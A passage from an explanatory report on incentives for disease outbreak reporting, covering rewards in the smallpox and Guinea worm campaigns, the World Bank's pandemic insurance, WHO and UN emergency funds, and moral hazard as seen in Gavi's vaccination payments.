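Consent rules do slow some uses of viruses, and a delay of three weeks or three months is long in an epidemic. The seasonal flu cases are too numerous and specific to dismiss, even if manufacturers compiled most of them. In the French and Cambodian cases, the virus was available and only its legal status was unresolved.

The evidence that asking for benefits causes the delay is weaker. Switzerland asked for no benefits and still caused a delay, Brazil had a law without regulations, and in Rotterdam the recipient set the terms. In all three cases, somebody had to work out permission after the virus was already wanted. The PIP Framework avoids this for pandemic flu by having laboratories consent in advance to standard terms. For sequences, the members of the biodiversity convention instead ask large companies that profit from such data to pay 1 percent of their profits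 or 0.1 percent of their revenue into a common fund. These payments do not delay individual downloads, but manufacturers worry about having to pay under several systems at once.

There is even less evidence that countries stop sharing without fair terms. Indonesia did stop sending bird flu samples for this reason before the Nagoya Protocol existed, so the absence of a consent law does not guarantee free exchange. But that is one country, and the figures for pandemic flu do not show that countries shared more after 2011. Nobody knows how many of the 40 delayed flu viruses would have arrived promptly without consent laws, or how many governments would have stopped sharing if they had no legal say over how their samples were used.

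### Slower samples and slower warnings

Almost all of these delays came after the warning. Zika was already known to be in Brazil when laboratories were asking for samples, and the seasonal flu viruses belonged to familiar types. A government does not need a focal point's consent to notify WHO of an outbreak, so a consent law may delay a test or a vaccine by months without delaying the warning.

The exception is a country that cannot identify a new pathogen by itself, because it has to send a sample abroad before anyone knows what to warn about. Detecting pandemic flu also depends on routine samples, and GISAID argues that the network may be slower to notice a pandemic strain if fewer of them arrive. The consent rules usually do not cover diagnostic samples, but laboratory staff are often unsure whether they are liable for what others later do with the material, so some may hesitate to send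 it.

The MERS case shows how much can depend on a single shipped sample. In September 2012 Zaki posted a notice about the new virus on ProMED, an international disease alert service. Doctors in London who were treating a Qatari man with lung and kidney failure saw the notice, and the virus from their patient matched the sequence from Rotterdam. Saudi Arabia's deputy health minister later complained that the government had not known of the discovery for three months. A rule requiring official permission to ship samples would have kept the government informed, but it might also have prevented the discovery. The hospital in Jeddah fired Zaki under government pressure after the notice appeared, and a share in a future vaccine would not have compensated him for that.

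## Cash rewards for reporting smallpox and Guinea worm cases

In the campaigns against smallpox and Guinea worm, health officials paid ordinary people to notice and report cases, which has to happen before anyone can argue over samples. The sums were small and went to villagers, nomads and junior health workers rather than governments. *Smallpox and Its Eradication* (Fenner and colleagues, 1988), WHO's official history, gives the fullest account of the smallpox rewards. Several of its authors had helped run the campaign and so had a stake in how people remembered it, though they describe its failures in some detail.

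### Why the last cases are worth paying for

At the end of 1974, smallpox was present in only 285 of India's more than 575,000 villages. A worker could search for months without seeing a case and lose interest. In areas free of smallpox, supervisors kept searchers alert by having them also look for chickenpox and measles. After India's first big search in 1973, supervisors reported that workers had covered 90 percent of the villages, but independent teams found that the true figure was less than half.

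A few missed cases could undo much of the work. Bangladesh had 91 infected villages at the end of October 1974. Famine after severe floods then displaced many people, and by April 1975 the country had 1,280 infected villages. According to *Bangladesh*, the history's chapter on that country, a beggar living in a northern marketplace died of smallpox in December 1974, and 48 people in 18 villages fell ill after visiting the market.

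Rewards suit this stage because villagers often know about a sick neighbour long before an official does, and the programme pays only when it finds a case. As cases become rarer, the programme can afford to offer more for each one.

### The smallpox rewards

Indonesia first offered a reward in 1972, after officials discovered a large outbreak in a part of Java they had thought free of smallpox. People reported many rashes, but none turned out to be smallpox. Several southern Indian states soon copied the idea. Many other officials resisted because they feared people would then expect money for reporting any illness. Fenner and colleagues call this fear unfounded.

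The rewards generally rose as smallpox disappeared:

| Place and date | Reward | US dollars | Smallpox at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southern Indian states, from 1972 | 10–25 rupees | $1.30–3.25 | None or almost none |
| Bangladesh, August 1974 | 50 takas | $6.50 | 280 infected villages |
| All of India, October 1974 | 50 rupees | $6.25 | About 2,100 active outbreaks |
| India, end of 1974 | 100 rupees | $12.50 | 285 active outbreaks |
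| India, July 1975 | 1,000 rupees | $125 | None since May |
| Bhola Island, Bangladesh, November 1975 | 500 takas | $33 | One known patient in all of Asia |
| Somalia, March 1977 | 200 shillings | $32 | No reported case since January |
| Worldwide, 1978 | | $1,000 | None |

Some Indian workers earned 10 rupees a day or less, so the 1975 reward was worth at least 100 days of their wages. Staff considered a larger reward but decided people would not believe it.

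According to *India and the Himalayan Area*, the history's chapter on India, from October 1974 a person claiming the reward had to report an outbreak unknown to officials, with at least one case in the previous six weeks. Under a procedure introduced a few months later, health centres entered every suspected case in a "rumour register". A local health officer visited the patient immediately, and an epidemiologist confirmed the diagnosis. If they were unsure, they assumed it was smallpox and posted guards at the house. They also sent specimens from each new outbreak to a laboratory.

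The main abuse was that health workers kept quiet about the reward so they could claim it themselves. In April 1975, only 30 percent of Bangladeshi villagers knew about it. India and Bangladesh dealt with this by paying both the person who reported an outbreak and the health worker who took or confirmed the report. By September, 70 percent of Bangladeshi villagers knew about the reward.

### What the rewards found

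Fenner and colleagues write that offering a reward was ultimately the most effective way to get prompt reports of smallpox. Their figures support this better for some countries than for others. In India, house-to-house searches found 62 percent of outbreaks in 1974 and 1975, while the public reported only 8 percent. But in the Indian states where smallpox was no longer endemic, the public's share rose from 15 percent in early 1974 to 36 percent in 1975. In Bangladesh, the public reported 46 percent (55) of the last 119 outbreaks.

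Somalia had the strongest results. It publicised its reward before it had organised house-to-house searches, and young nomads found it profitable to travel widely looking for cases. Among 141 outbreaks in 1977 for which Fenner and colleagues give the source of detection, the public reported 48 percent and searches found 37 percent. By late August, 77 percent of settled people and 70 percent of nomads knew about the reward, according to *Somalia and Djibouti*, another chapter of the history.

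These figures cannot show how many people would have reported a case without the money, because the campaigns were also hiring more searchers and epidemiologists, and the searchers themselves told people about the reward. Still, the reward did not need to produce many extra reports to be worthwhile. Bangladesh paid out $27,280 in total, while its smallpox programme was spending $125,000 a week. In India, containing a typical outbreak cost about $2,700 in 1975, so a $12.50 reward saved far more than it cost if it helped to catch an outbreak before it spread to a second village.

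WHO's offer of $1,000 in 1978 had a different purpose, which was to help show that smallpox was gone. Many people reported rashes, but none had smallpox. Because the reward was large, the lack of a confirmed case was useful evidence, provided that people in remote areas had heard about the offer. WHO's *Smallpox* (2010), a collection of campaign posters, includes one that advertised it.

### Guinea worm

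People catch Guinea worm by drinking water that contains the parasite's larvae. About a year after infection, a long worm emerges through the skin, usually on the leg or foot. If the patient steps into a pond to ease the pain, the worm releases new larvae and the cycle starts again. There is no vaccine, so programmes concentrate on finding patients early and keeping them out of the water, an approach they call containment.

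Guinea worm afflicted millions of people when the Carter Center, an American charity, began its eradication programme in the 1980s. Only 10 people had it in 2025, the lowest number ever recorded, according to the Carter Center's *Guinea Worm Disease Reaches All-Time Low* (2026). The Associated Press (2026) reports four cases each in Chad and Ethiopia and two in South Sudan. In 2024 there were 15 human cases and 664 animal infections, according to the CDC's *Progress Toward Eradication of Dracunculiasis (Guinea Worm Disease)*. Animals are now the larger problem, with a preliminary count of 683 animal infections in 2025, including 445 in Cameroon and 147 in Chad.

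Most programmes therefore pay for animals as well as people. Cameroon offers about $162 for a human case and $16 for an animal. Angola offers about $55 for a human case and $28 for an animal, and the Carter Center (2026) specifies that the case must be confirmed. In South Sudan, Eye Radio's *Lakes state announces cash reward for Guinea worm reporting* describes an offer of 400,000 South Sudanese pounds for a confirmed case in a person or in a domestic or wild animal.

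Very few reports turn out to be true. Programmes call each report of a possible case a rumour, and in 2025 they investigated more than a million, nearly all within 24 hours (Carter Center). Chad alone investigated 290,229 rumours about people and 98,446 about animals. In a survey of 2,026 people in Chad's endemic areas, 61 percent knew about the reward (Carter Center, 2026). Cameroon recorded 4,707 rumours, and 71 percent of people in its most affected area knew about the reward (Carter Center, 2026). An earlier survey in Cameroon put awareness at 85 percent but covered only 87 people (Carter Center).

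A low number of false reports can be a bad sign. Angola investigated only 88 animal rumours in 2025 and had 70 infected animals. People there may be reporting only when they are sure, in which case some infections are probably going unnoticed.

A report also has to come early enough to keep the patient out of the water. In Ethiopia, a 32-year-old man entered a containment centre on 16 June 2025, and his worm began to emerge the next day, according to the Carter Center. Chad contained only one of its four human cases that year. A cash reward for a confirmed case gives people a reason to report it, but if it pays the same amount however late the report comes, they have little reason to hurry unless someone else might claim it first.

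### The cost of finding one true case

When most reports are false, checking them costs far more than the rewards. The cost of finding one true case is

n × v + R

where n is the number of reports for each true case, v is the cost of checking a report and R is the reward.

Chad's figures for 2025 give an n (the number of rumours checked per true case) of about 72,600 for humans. A village volunteer can dismiss most rumours quickly, so each check might cost $2. At that rate, and with a reward of $162, as in Cameroon, each true case costs about $145,000 to find, and the reward is about 0.1% of that. For animals in Cameroon, n is only about 11. With the same $2 check and a $16 reward, an infected animal costs about $37 to find, and the reward is more than 40% of that.

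Chad could double the reward for a human case at almost no direct cost. But a larger reward might also attract more false reports, and a 10 percent increase in those would add $14,500 to the cost of finding each true case. Paying only for confirmed cases is essential, because if Chad had paid $162 for every human rumour in 2025, it would have owed $47 million.

It can be worth spending $145,000 to find one patient, because a single missed patient can contaminate a village's water and prolong the whole programme by at least a year. False reports are also useful, since a country must eventually show that it has no cases left, and hundreds of thousands of investigated rumours help to show that people were looking.

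### False claims, hidden cases and the sense of duty

One worry about rewards is that people will invent cases. Someone paid only for confirmed cases gains nothing by inventing them, but a searcher on a wage may benefit from doing so. In late 1977 and early 1978, Somali staff investigated 410 smallpox rumours in the Ogaden desert. Some searchers believed they had to keep finding rumours to justify their jobs, and they reported an alarming number. Laboratory tests on 151 specimens found no smallpox.

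That safeguard depends on an accurate test. In the autumn of 1975 a Japanese team brought a new rapid test for smallpox to Bangladesh. It gave positive results for many patients who had only chickenpox, and health workers started containment work for outbreaks that did not exist. Staff became very suspicious of the test when a sample from a boil on a WHO adviser's back also tested positive. A programme that paid rewards based on that test would have paid for many false cases.

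People might also delay reporting a real case until the reward rises. This was difficult with smallpox because the patient recovered or died within weeks, India paid only for recent cases, and a neighbour might report the case first. India's records show no sign that people were waiting. The share of outbreaks that officials detected within two weeks of the first case rose from 38 percent in late 1973 to 67 percent in early 1975, while the reward was increasing. Better searches probably explain much of the rise, but widespread waiting would have lowered the figure.

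People did hide smallpox cases, but Fenner and colleagues mostly give reasons unrelated to the rewards. Some Indian villagers had religious objections to vaccination or feared that officials would take the patient to hospital. Officials hid cases to protect themselves. Indiana University Libraries' *Bangladesh* describes a policy that held vaccinators responsible for outbreaks in their area and punished them for reporting any. A 1972 survey of one badly affected subdistrict found that more than 90 percent of cases had gone unreported. The government scrapped the policy, but in 1975 the health secretary made senior staff promise to resign if anyone found smallpox after a certain date, and they began suppressing reports again. A reward of 50 takas would do little to persuade officials to report a case if they expected to lose their jobs for it.

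Another objection is that payment may weaken people's sense of duty, so they stop reporting once the money ends. Evidence from Chad is mildly reassuring, though it does not show what would happen if the country stopped paying. *Community-based Guinea worm surveillance in Chad* (Rubenstein, Roy and colleagues, 2021) found that villagers' main reason for reporting a case was to get care for the sick person. Villages where more people knew about the reward for animals also had more reported cases in dogs. The reward may have increased reporting, or health workers may have talked about it more in places with many infected dogs.

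### Why this works for individuals

In the rule given at the start, C is usually very small for a villager who reports a neighbour's rash. The villager has to walk to the health centre and perhaps put up with some bad feeling, so a reward of a few days' wages is enough. Because anyone in the village can claim the reward, a family that wants to keep its illness secret has to rely on everyone who knows to stay silent.

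A patient's family has more to lose from reporting a case than other people do, so the smallpox programmes had to reduce that loss as well as pay for reports. In Somalia, officials traditionally sent patients to isolation camps as far as 100 kilometres from home, and nomads hid the sick to avoid this. The programme began isolating patients near their own group, behind a barrier of thorn bushes. It paid each patient 5 shillings ($0.80) a day to stay there and paid members of the group to build the shelter and bring food. Indian staff housed and fed beggars with smallpox, who could not otherwise afford to stop begging. Health workers also had a reason not to report outbreaks, because at first anyone who found one had to help contain it. India later assigned detection and containment to different people.

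Checking a report was also easy. Health workers carried a card with a picture of a smallpox patient, so villagers knew what to look for, and a trained doctor could usually confirm or rule out smallpox by examining the patient. Both sides knew in advance what would count as a case, which would be impossible with a reward for reporting a disease that has not yet appeared.

### Why it is harder with governments

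A government can lose hundreds of millions of dollars by reporting an outbreak, as Peru did with cholera, and no health programme can pay rewards that large. A government can also stop others from checking its claims. It faces less competition for a reward than a villager does, because nobody else can officially report the outbreak on its behalf, although foreign laboratories may still discover it.

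Somalia was undercounting smallpox cases before it offered a reward for reporting them. In the autumn of 1976, WHO staff proposed paying people to report smallpox in the capital, Mogadishu, and the government refused. It also stopped WHO's epidemiologists from visiting houses with Somali health staff or questioning patients in hospital. The official count for 1976 was 34 hospital patients, but an unofficial hospital register, which WHO did not see until 1978, listed more than 500.

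The health minister wanted $2 million before allowing WHO to take part in a national search. This was over 60,000 times the reward a nomad later received for reporting a case. WHO considered the demand exorbitant and did not have the money. In January 1977, after a private meeting between WHO officials and a Somali member of its Executive Board, the two sides settled on $350,000. The government also asked that the search not document earlier outbreaks, which suggests it cared about embarrassment as well as money.

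The reward began in March, and reported cases rose from 157 in April to 1,388 in June, partly because the epidemic was still growing. Nomads were willing to reveal outbreaks for $32 each, but WHO could offer them the money only after the government agreed.

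## Emergency funds that pay after an outbreak is declared

No international body pays governments for reporting an outbreak the way Somalia's smallpox programme paid nomads. A government that reports can hope for help from several emergency funds with the cost of fighting the outbreak. This help is A in the rule set out at the start, and it encourages an early warning only if the government expects to get it by warning early.

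Some funds release money when an official or a board judges that an emergency deserves it. Others use a measured trigger and pay once an agreed measure, such as the number of deaths, passes a threshold. Madhav, Oppenheim and Stefan (2025) explain in *Designing Trigger Mechanisms for Epidemic and Pandemic Financing and Response* that with a measured trigger, money can arrive within days or weeks because nobody has to assess the damage first, and political pressure during the crisis has less influence on the decision. But a trigger can miss a disaster that its designers did not anticipate, even though an official could respond to it. Some funds pay when WHO declares an international emergency, which is a matter of expert judgement. Madhav and colleagues warn that attaching money to a declaration could bias the decision to make it.

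### The World Bank's pandemic insurance

The World Bank launched the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility (PEF) in 2016, after donors had been slow to pay for the response to Ebola in West Africa. It offered grants to the world's poorest countries through a cash window and an insurance window. The cash window held donors' money, and a steering body whose voting members were Australia, Germany and Japan decided when to pay it out. The insurance window, which opened in July 2017, could pay up to $425 million, but only if an outbreak met preset, measurable criteria.

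Most of the insurance came from bonds. Investors lent $320 million and would get it back in July 2020 unless an outbreak met the conditions, in which case the facility would keep some or all of it. Insurance companies promised the other $105 million. According to the World Bank (2017), Class A bonds covered flu and coronaviruses and paid 6.5 percentage points above a standard interest rate. The riskier Class B bonds covered coronaviruses, Ebola and its relatives, and three other diseases, and paid 11.1 points above it. Donors paid the $107.2 million in insurance premiums, so the poor countries got their cover free.

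The World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists the conditions for a coronavirus payout, and Next Finance's *The Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility* adds the higher death threshold for Class A.

| Condition | Threshold for a coronavirus | If a country warns early and contains the virus |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting time | 12 weeks from the start of the outbreak | The outbreak may be over by then |
| Cases | A rolling total of at least 250 | The total may stay below 250 |
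| Deaths | 250 for Class B, more than 2,500 for Class A | The total probably stays too low |
| Spread | About 20 deaths in each of at least two countries | No second country has 20 deaths |
| Confirmation | More than 20 percent of cases confirmed | Good laboratories can achieve this |
| Growth | Cases rising exponentially | Cases stop rising |

Suppose a government reports a new coronavirus after five deaths, isolates patients at once and ends the outbreak in eight weeks with 40 deaths. The insurance pays nothing. If another government delays its report and the virus kills 300 people at home and 25 in a neighbouring country, the insurance can pay, provided cases are still rising in the thirteenth week. A government that hid its outbreak for good would get nothing, because the conditions require confirmed cases. The insurance therefore gives governments a reason to report eventually, but little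 reason to report in the first week instead of the tenth.

The grants were also small compared with the losses that deter governments from reporting outbreaks. The largest grant any country received for COVID-19 was $15 million, while the earlier example required $280 million.

### Ebola without a payout

An Ebola outbreak that began in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018 lasted until 2020, and the insurance window never paid for it. By December 2018 deaths had passed the level for a 30 percent payout from Class B, according to Artemis, a news service that covers catastrophe bonds. That would have been $45 million. But the spread condition required 20 deaths in a second country, and only four people died in Uganda, after a family crossed the border to seek treatment. The response was supposed to keep Ebola out of neighbouring countries, so achieving that aim meant forgoing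 the insurance money.

The cash window did pay $50 million for this outbreak in 2019, after paying $11.4 million for an earlier one in 2018. In 2018, the government and its partners funded the whole $56.8 million response plan within two days, according to a World Bank statement on PreventionWeb. The cash went to WHO and UNICEF at the Congolese government's request.

Madhav and colleagues point out that the Bank designed the insurance for epidemics in several countries. They reasonably argue that critics should therefore have attacked what it covered and not only the trigger. Almost every outbreak starts in one country, so a government deciding whether to report one at that stage could not count on the insurance.

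### The COVID-19 payout and the facility's end

China passed 20 COVID-19 deaths on 23 January 2020 and Iran on 27 February, according to Freethink's *Why aren’t the World Bank’s pandemic bonds helping fight COVID-19?*. The bonds' 12-week wait lasted until late March. The growth condition was the last to be met, because the calculation for 31 March needed data up to 13 April. On 17 April, 11 weeks after WHO declared an international emergency, AIR Worldwide, which did the calculations, reported that the outbreak had met every condition.

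The insurance paid $195.84 million, which was all of Class B and 16.67 percent of Class A. On 27 April the steering body divided it among 64 countries according to their population and reported cases, with more for fragile states. The last of the investors' money reached the facility on 15 May, according to the World Bank's *Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility*, and the last grants went out by the end of September. Deaths in China and Iran were the first to meet the spread condition, but neither country was poor enough to qualify for a grant.

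Lawrence Summers, a former chief economist of the Bank, called the facility "an embarrassing mistake". *The devil's in the detail*, a 2025 appraisal of this kind of finance, quotes him blaming governments that wanted an initiative for a summit and officials who liked the sound of private-sector involvement. According to *Consider inequality*, an article from early in the pandemic, only two outbreaks since 2006 would have met the insurance criteria. Others objected that aid money was going to private insurers as premiums, and that the growth formula was hard for outsiders to check. Madhav and colleagues think investors' demands help explain the complexity. Investors wanted indisputable proof that an epidemic was worsening before they lost their money, while countries wanted to be paid as early as possible.

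The Bank answered that it had chosen the triggers with WHO from historical data, and that the insurance was only one of two windows. It also said that the poorest countries had reported only 4,653 cases, or 0.62 percent of the world's reported total, when the outbreak met the conditions. By that measure the money came early in their epidemics, but many of these countries could test few people, so their true share was probably higher. The Bank also pointed out that the payout exceeded the premiums, and Meenan likewise notes in *The future of pandemic financing* that the facility paid out more than the public money invested in it. This depended on luck, because the bonds matured on 15 July 2020. If the pandemic had come a year later, donors would have paid $107.2 million for insurance that never paid out. The Bank did not renew the insurance, and it closed the facility on 30 April 2021.

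A measured trigger can be set much earlier than this. Madhav and colleagues describe a policy for Senegal from African Risk Capacity, an African insurance body. For Ebola and related viruses, it pays based on the number of laboratory-confirmed cases and is meant to get money out at the start of an epidemic. But case counts are least reliable then, and the countries that most need the money often have the fewest laboratories to confirm cases.

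### The WHO and UN emergency funds

WHO decides case by case whether to pay from its Contingency Fund for Emergencies, and it can release money within 24 hours of a request. WHO's *Allocations* shows that the fund sometimes pays before anyone knows the cause of an illness. On 2 May 2026 WHO released $50,000 to investigate an undiagnosed respiratory illness in Cape Verde, and in 2024 it gave $15,000 for a suspected haemorrhagic fever in Burundi. When Ebola broke out again in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, WHO released $500,000 on 15 May 2026, two days before it declared an international emergency. It released another $3.4 million for that country and Uganda on 19 May.

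Of these funds, this one comes closest to rewarding an early warning, because a government can get help before many people have died. But WHO spends the money itself, on experts, laboratory work and supplies, for example, so the government receives no cash. The sums are also modest. In 2025 the fund released $29.6 million for 24 emergencies, an average of about $1.2 million each. The largest amount, $5 million, went to the response to an earthquake in Myanmar.

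The fund is also short of money. According to WHO, contributions fell from $80 million in 2022 to $10.6 million in 2025, and in 2025 the fund paid out almost three times what it took in. *WHO Member States Warn of Acute Operational Risks Amidst Severe Budget Cuts* (Sassmannshausen, 2026) reported that the balance in May 2026 was below $20 million, against a target of $100 million. Donors have since given more, and WHO's *Contingency Fund for Emergencies (CFE)* puts contributions for 2026 at $19.5 million by mid-November, including one small pledge. A government can still expect a fast first payment, but WHO could not finance a large response from this fund for long.

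The UN's Central Emergency Response Fund (CERF) is much larger and covers humanitarian crises of every kind. CERF says that in a sudden crisis, the work it funds begins on average within 48 hours of a request. On 2 October 2026 it allocated $160 million to 12 neglected crises, or about $13 million each, according to allAfrica's *UN Releases $160 Million to Save Lives in 12 Underfunded Humanitarian Crises* (2026). This money doesn't go to governments either. IANS, an Indian news agency, reports that CERF works with more than 20 UN agencies and hundreds of partners. CERF says donors announced just over $300 million for 2026, down from $351 million a year earlier. The UN had asked for $1 billion, according to the title of DevelopmentAid's *UN seeks $1 billion for emergency fund as contributions fall*.

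CERF has shown that a fund can pay on a warning alone. It released money for a flood in Bangladesh 16 minutes after the early warnings, and aid workers reached people five days before the flood peaked. Floods suit this approach because forecasts come from weather and river data, and a government loses little by publishing them. But when a new disease appears, often only the government that would suffer from revealing the first cases knows about them.

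### The Pandemic Fund

The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank hosts, mainly pays for surveillance, laboratories and trained staff before any outbreak. In February 2026 it awarded $499.6 million to 20 projects (Fletcher 2026, *The Crisis That Didn't Happen*). Like the flu framework's laboratory money, these grants can help a government find an outbreak but do not reward it for reporting one.

The fund can also pay during an emergency. In 2024 it fast-tracked $128.9 million for the response to mpox, a viral disease, in sub-Saharan Africa (Green, 2024, *The Pandemic Fund considers an emergency financing model*). It then set rules for doing this again. Under the Pandemic Fund's *Emergency Financing Procedures* (2025), the main trigger is WHO's declaration of an international emergency, but the fund's board must still decide whether to act. To qualify, a country needs laboratory-confirmed cases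 and either an existing project or a current application. The process can take up to seven weeks for an existing project and nine for an application that experts have not yet reviewed.

The board moved faster than that over Ebola in 2026. It approved emergency funding by 29 May, 12 days after WHO's declaration, according to the Pandemic Fund's *Statement from the Voting Members of the Governing Board* (2026). The total, up to $220.6 million, was far more than WHO's own fund could offer. But up to $175.7 million of it was money from projects already under way, which countries could redirect to the outbreak, according to allAfrica's *Pandemic Fund Announces Emergency Funding for Ebola Response* (2026). Being allowed to redirect an existing grant is useful in an emergency, but it adds much less to A than new money would.

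The World Bank has also been preparing a "Day Zero" framework, which would let countries use Bank finance to buy vaccines before regulators approve them. Britain supports the framework because countries could use it "when warning signs first appear", according to *UK Pledges Up to £100 Million to CEPI* (2026). The Center for Global Development's *Getting the World Bank's New At-Risk Financing Plans Across the Finish Line* proposes that countries that commit money early should get priority for their orders. This priority would reward early buyers, who need not be the countries that gave the warning.

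### Compensation for lost trade and travel

These funds all pay for fighting the outbreak, but the losses that deter governments from reporting are usually in trade and tourism. After the West African Ebola epidemic, a panel convened by Harvard and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine urged funders in 2015 to compensate countries for economic losses that might follow early reporting, and WHO's own review panel suggested considering insurance against the economic harm. Neither proposal led to a scheme that pays governments for such losses.

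Donors chose to spend on containment rather than compensate for losses. The record of a 2016 workshop at the US National Academies describes the World Bank's planned insurance as paying "to fund response, not losses". This choice is reasonable because money spent on contact tracing, unlike compensation paid to a hotel owner, can stop an epidemic from spreading to the donor's own country. The same record mentions debt relief from the International Monetary Fund after health emergencies, which can ease a poor country's finances but isn't given in exchange for prompt reporting.

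Cost is another obstacle. Peru's losses from reporting cholera were more than twice the $353 million that WHO's contingency fund received from 2015 to 2025. Even the $280 million in the earlier example, for one country and one outbreak, is nearly as much as donors pledged to CERF for all of 2026. Countries that impose travel bans are unlikely to agree to pay for the losses, because they regard the bans as justified.

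Somebody would also have to separate losses that the report caused from those that the disease would have caused anyway. Tourists may stay away because of a ban or because they fear infection. Private insurers can manage this problem for a single firm. Madhav and colleagues describe policies that pay businesses for disruption in an epidemic, including one triggered partly by official restrictions, but the policies require proof of loss, which takes time. A fixed payment for each week of travel bans would be quicker, though it would match the loss less closely. Any scheme would also have to guard against governments that exaggerate an outbreak to get money.

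Under the 2024 amendments to the IHR, states should maintain or increase their domestic health-security funding, within their means, and cooperate on finance for countries that need it. States still receive no compensation for lost trade or travel under these provisions or the Coordinating Financial Mechanism.

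## How aid and compensation distort what is reported

Paying governments more when they report outbreaks would not necessarily bring earlier or more accurate reports. A government that expects others to cover its losses may do less to prevent them, and officials whose budget depends on a reported figure have a reason to change it. Both are forms of moral hazard, the tendency to take less care, or to report differently, because someone else will bear the losses. In *The Economics of "Natural" Disasters*, Werker (2013) notes that insured people may take higher risks, and that people buy less insurance of their own when the government provides it free.

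An insurer can write a contract that denies payment to careless customers, but a humanitarian donor finds it much harder to refuse aid. In a 1975 essay, the economist James Buchanan called this the Samaritan's dilemma: a helper who cannot refuse help weakens the recipient's reason to take care. Suppose a government could spend $10 million on flood defences that would prevent $30 million of damage from a coming flood. If it had to pay for the repairs itself, it would build the defences. If it expects donors to cover $25 million of the repairs, it saves money by not building them, because the flood will cost it only $5 million.

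According to the economics site ProMarket, Buchanan saw the dilemma as partly a matter of "strategic courage", which here would mean leaving the government to pay for its own flood damage. In an epidemic, withholding aid would punish patients for their government's silence and might let the disease reach the donors' own countries. This is why WHO cannot use aid as a bargaining tool in Malani and Laxminarayan's model.

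### Help that arrives either way

In the rule set out at the start, A includes only help that a state loses by staying silent. Suppose instead that donors send the same help to a state after others have exposed its concealment. Reporting still leaves the state with a net loss of C − R − A. Silence now costs it q(C + P − A) on average, because exposure brings the help along with the losses. Reporting is the better choice when:

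R + (1 − q)A > (1 − q)C − qP

The help now counts for (1 − q)A instead of A, so with q at 0.6, $100 million of help counts for only $40 million. In the earlier example the state needed an inducement of $280 million, so help alone would have to be worth $700 million. A cash reward keeps its full value if the state forfeits it by hiding the outbreak, so a reward of $240 million would be enough when combined with $100 million of help.

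Donors who cannot refuse to help still have some influence if early help is worth more than late help. If the help that follows exposure does only half as much good because it arrives late, the $100 million counts for $70 million.

### Paying for vaccination figures

The best-known case of over-reporting for money involves Gavi, an alliance that funds vaccination in poor countries. From 2000 it offered governments $20 for each additional child who received three doses of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis, as counted in the governments' own records. An outbreak fund pays for reports of outbreaks rather than vaccinations, but there too the recipient supplies the figure that determines the payment.

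*Tracking progress towards universal childhood immunisation and the impact of global initiatives* (Lim, Stein and colleagues, 2008) compared official figures with household surveys, in which interviewers ask families about their children's vaccinations. In the 51 countries that had received Gavi's payments for increasing vaccination, official figures showed 13.9 million additional vaccinated children by 2006, while the surveys suggested 7.4 million. Gavi had paid $290 million but would have owed about $150 million based on the surveys.

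Official and survey figures can differ without anyone having cheated. Gavi replied that surveys tend to give lower figures, perhaps because mothers forget vaccinations, and said the study had found no misuse of funds. The Center for Global Development's *New Lancet Article about GAVI Shows Need for Improved Monitoring of Immunization* (2008) adds that official figures exceed survey figures in rich countries too. Six of the countries in the study had overstated their increase about fourfold, but eight had understated it and so received less than they were due, which looks more like poor record-keeping than fraud.

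Lim and colleagues partly answered the point about memory by testing whether the gap within a country changed when the payments were in place. After allowing for trends over time, they found that it grew significantly. Gavi's payments to the health ministry would not make mothers' memories worse. Other changes at the same time could still have contributed, and David Bishai of Johns Hopkins University, whom HealthDay quotes, called the pattern "suggestive, but not conclusive".

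Sandefur and Glassman's *The Political Economy of Bad Data* (2014) reached a similar conclusion about Africa. In *Why African Stats Are Often Wrong*, published by the Center for Global Development, they put the resulting overestimate of vaccination coverage at 5 percent across 41 countries. Lim and colleagues found a much larger discrepancy, but the two findings are compatible because Gavi paid for increases. If coverage actually rises from 60 to 65 percent and officials report 70 percent, they overstate the level by only about 8 percent but double the increase, and with it the payment.

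They also found exaggeration in school enrolment, but there it misled the national government. Several African countries abolished school fees and gave schools a grant for each pupil instead. The gap between official and survey figures was 2.4 percentage points before the change and grew by roughly 10 points afterwards. A fund that pays a health ministry for outbreak reports could similarly lead districts to exaggerate if the ministry passes the money on to them according to their case counts.

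Some later evidence points the other way. Dolan and MacNeil (2017), in *Comparison of inflation of third dose diphtheria tetanus pertussis (DTP3) administrative coverage*, expected officials to exaggerate coverage of the vaccine Gavi had paid for more than coverage of others. They compared 71 surveys with official figures for children born around 2009 to 2013. The typical gap was 27 percentage points for that vaccine and between 26 and 30 points for the others, and the pattern was the same in countries eligible for Gavi's support. But Gavi had suspended the payments after the 2008 study while it reviewed them, so the incentive may have been weaker by then. A clinic that exaggerates the number of children it sees would also inflate the figures for every vaccine.

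The payments may also have done some good. *Has Gavi lived up to its promise?* used household surveys, which governments could not inflate, and estimated that vaccination against the same three diseases rose by about 8 percentage points in eligible countries. That estimate covers all of Gavi's support, so it does not show how much of the gain came from the payments.

### Whether aid makes governments less careful

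Cohen and Werker (2004), in *Towards an Understanding of the Root Causes of Forced Migration*, apply the Samaritan's dilemma to natural disasters. In their model, a government divides its money between disaster prevention and other uses. Governments differ in how much they value their people's welfare, their own political strength and money. If a disaster pushes people's welfare below a fixed minimum, foreign agencies raise it to that minimum. Below the minimum, an extra dollar spent on prevention doesn't improve people's final condition, because the agencies would have made up the difference. Cohen and Werker call this the bailout effect.

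A corrupt government may even profit from neglecting prevention. Let z be the share of aid that it steals, and c the share of each relief dollar lost because relief is less efficient than prevention. For every dollar the government fails to spend on prevention, agencies must send 1/[(1 − z)(1 − c)] dollars after a disaster. If z is 10 percent and c is 20 percent, they must send $1.39. The government steals 14 cents of that and also keeps the dollar it saved. Cohen and Werker call this the racket effect and expect it to be strongest among poor governments and rebel movements with few other sources of income. During the 2001 war in Afghanistan, for example, the Taliban charged the World Food Program $32 for each ton of food it brought in.

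Cohen and Werker's evidence that aid reduces prevention is much weaker than their argument. They expect governments that cannot count on foreign help to prepare better. Libya, isolated under Muammar Qadhafi, had one recorded natural disaster after 1969 and no recorded deaths from it, while neighbouring Tunisia had 11 disasters and 828 deaths. Natural disasters killed 808 people in South Africa during almost three decades of sanctions and 920 in the 13 years after they ended, though deaths in Africa as a whole fell by more than 90 percent. But isolated governments also have a reason to hide deaths, which is why Cohen and Werker decided against a formal statistical analysis. They acknowledge that Sudan and North Korea were also isolated and suffered terrible disasters.

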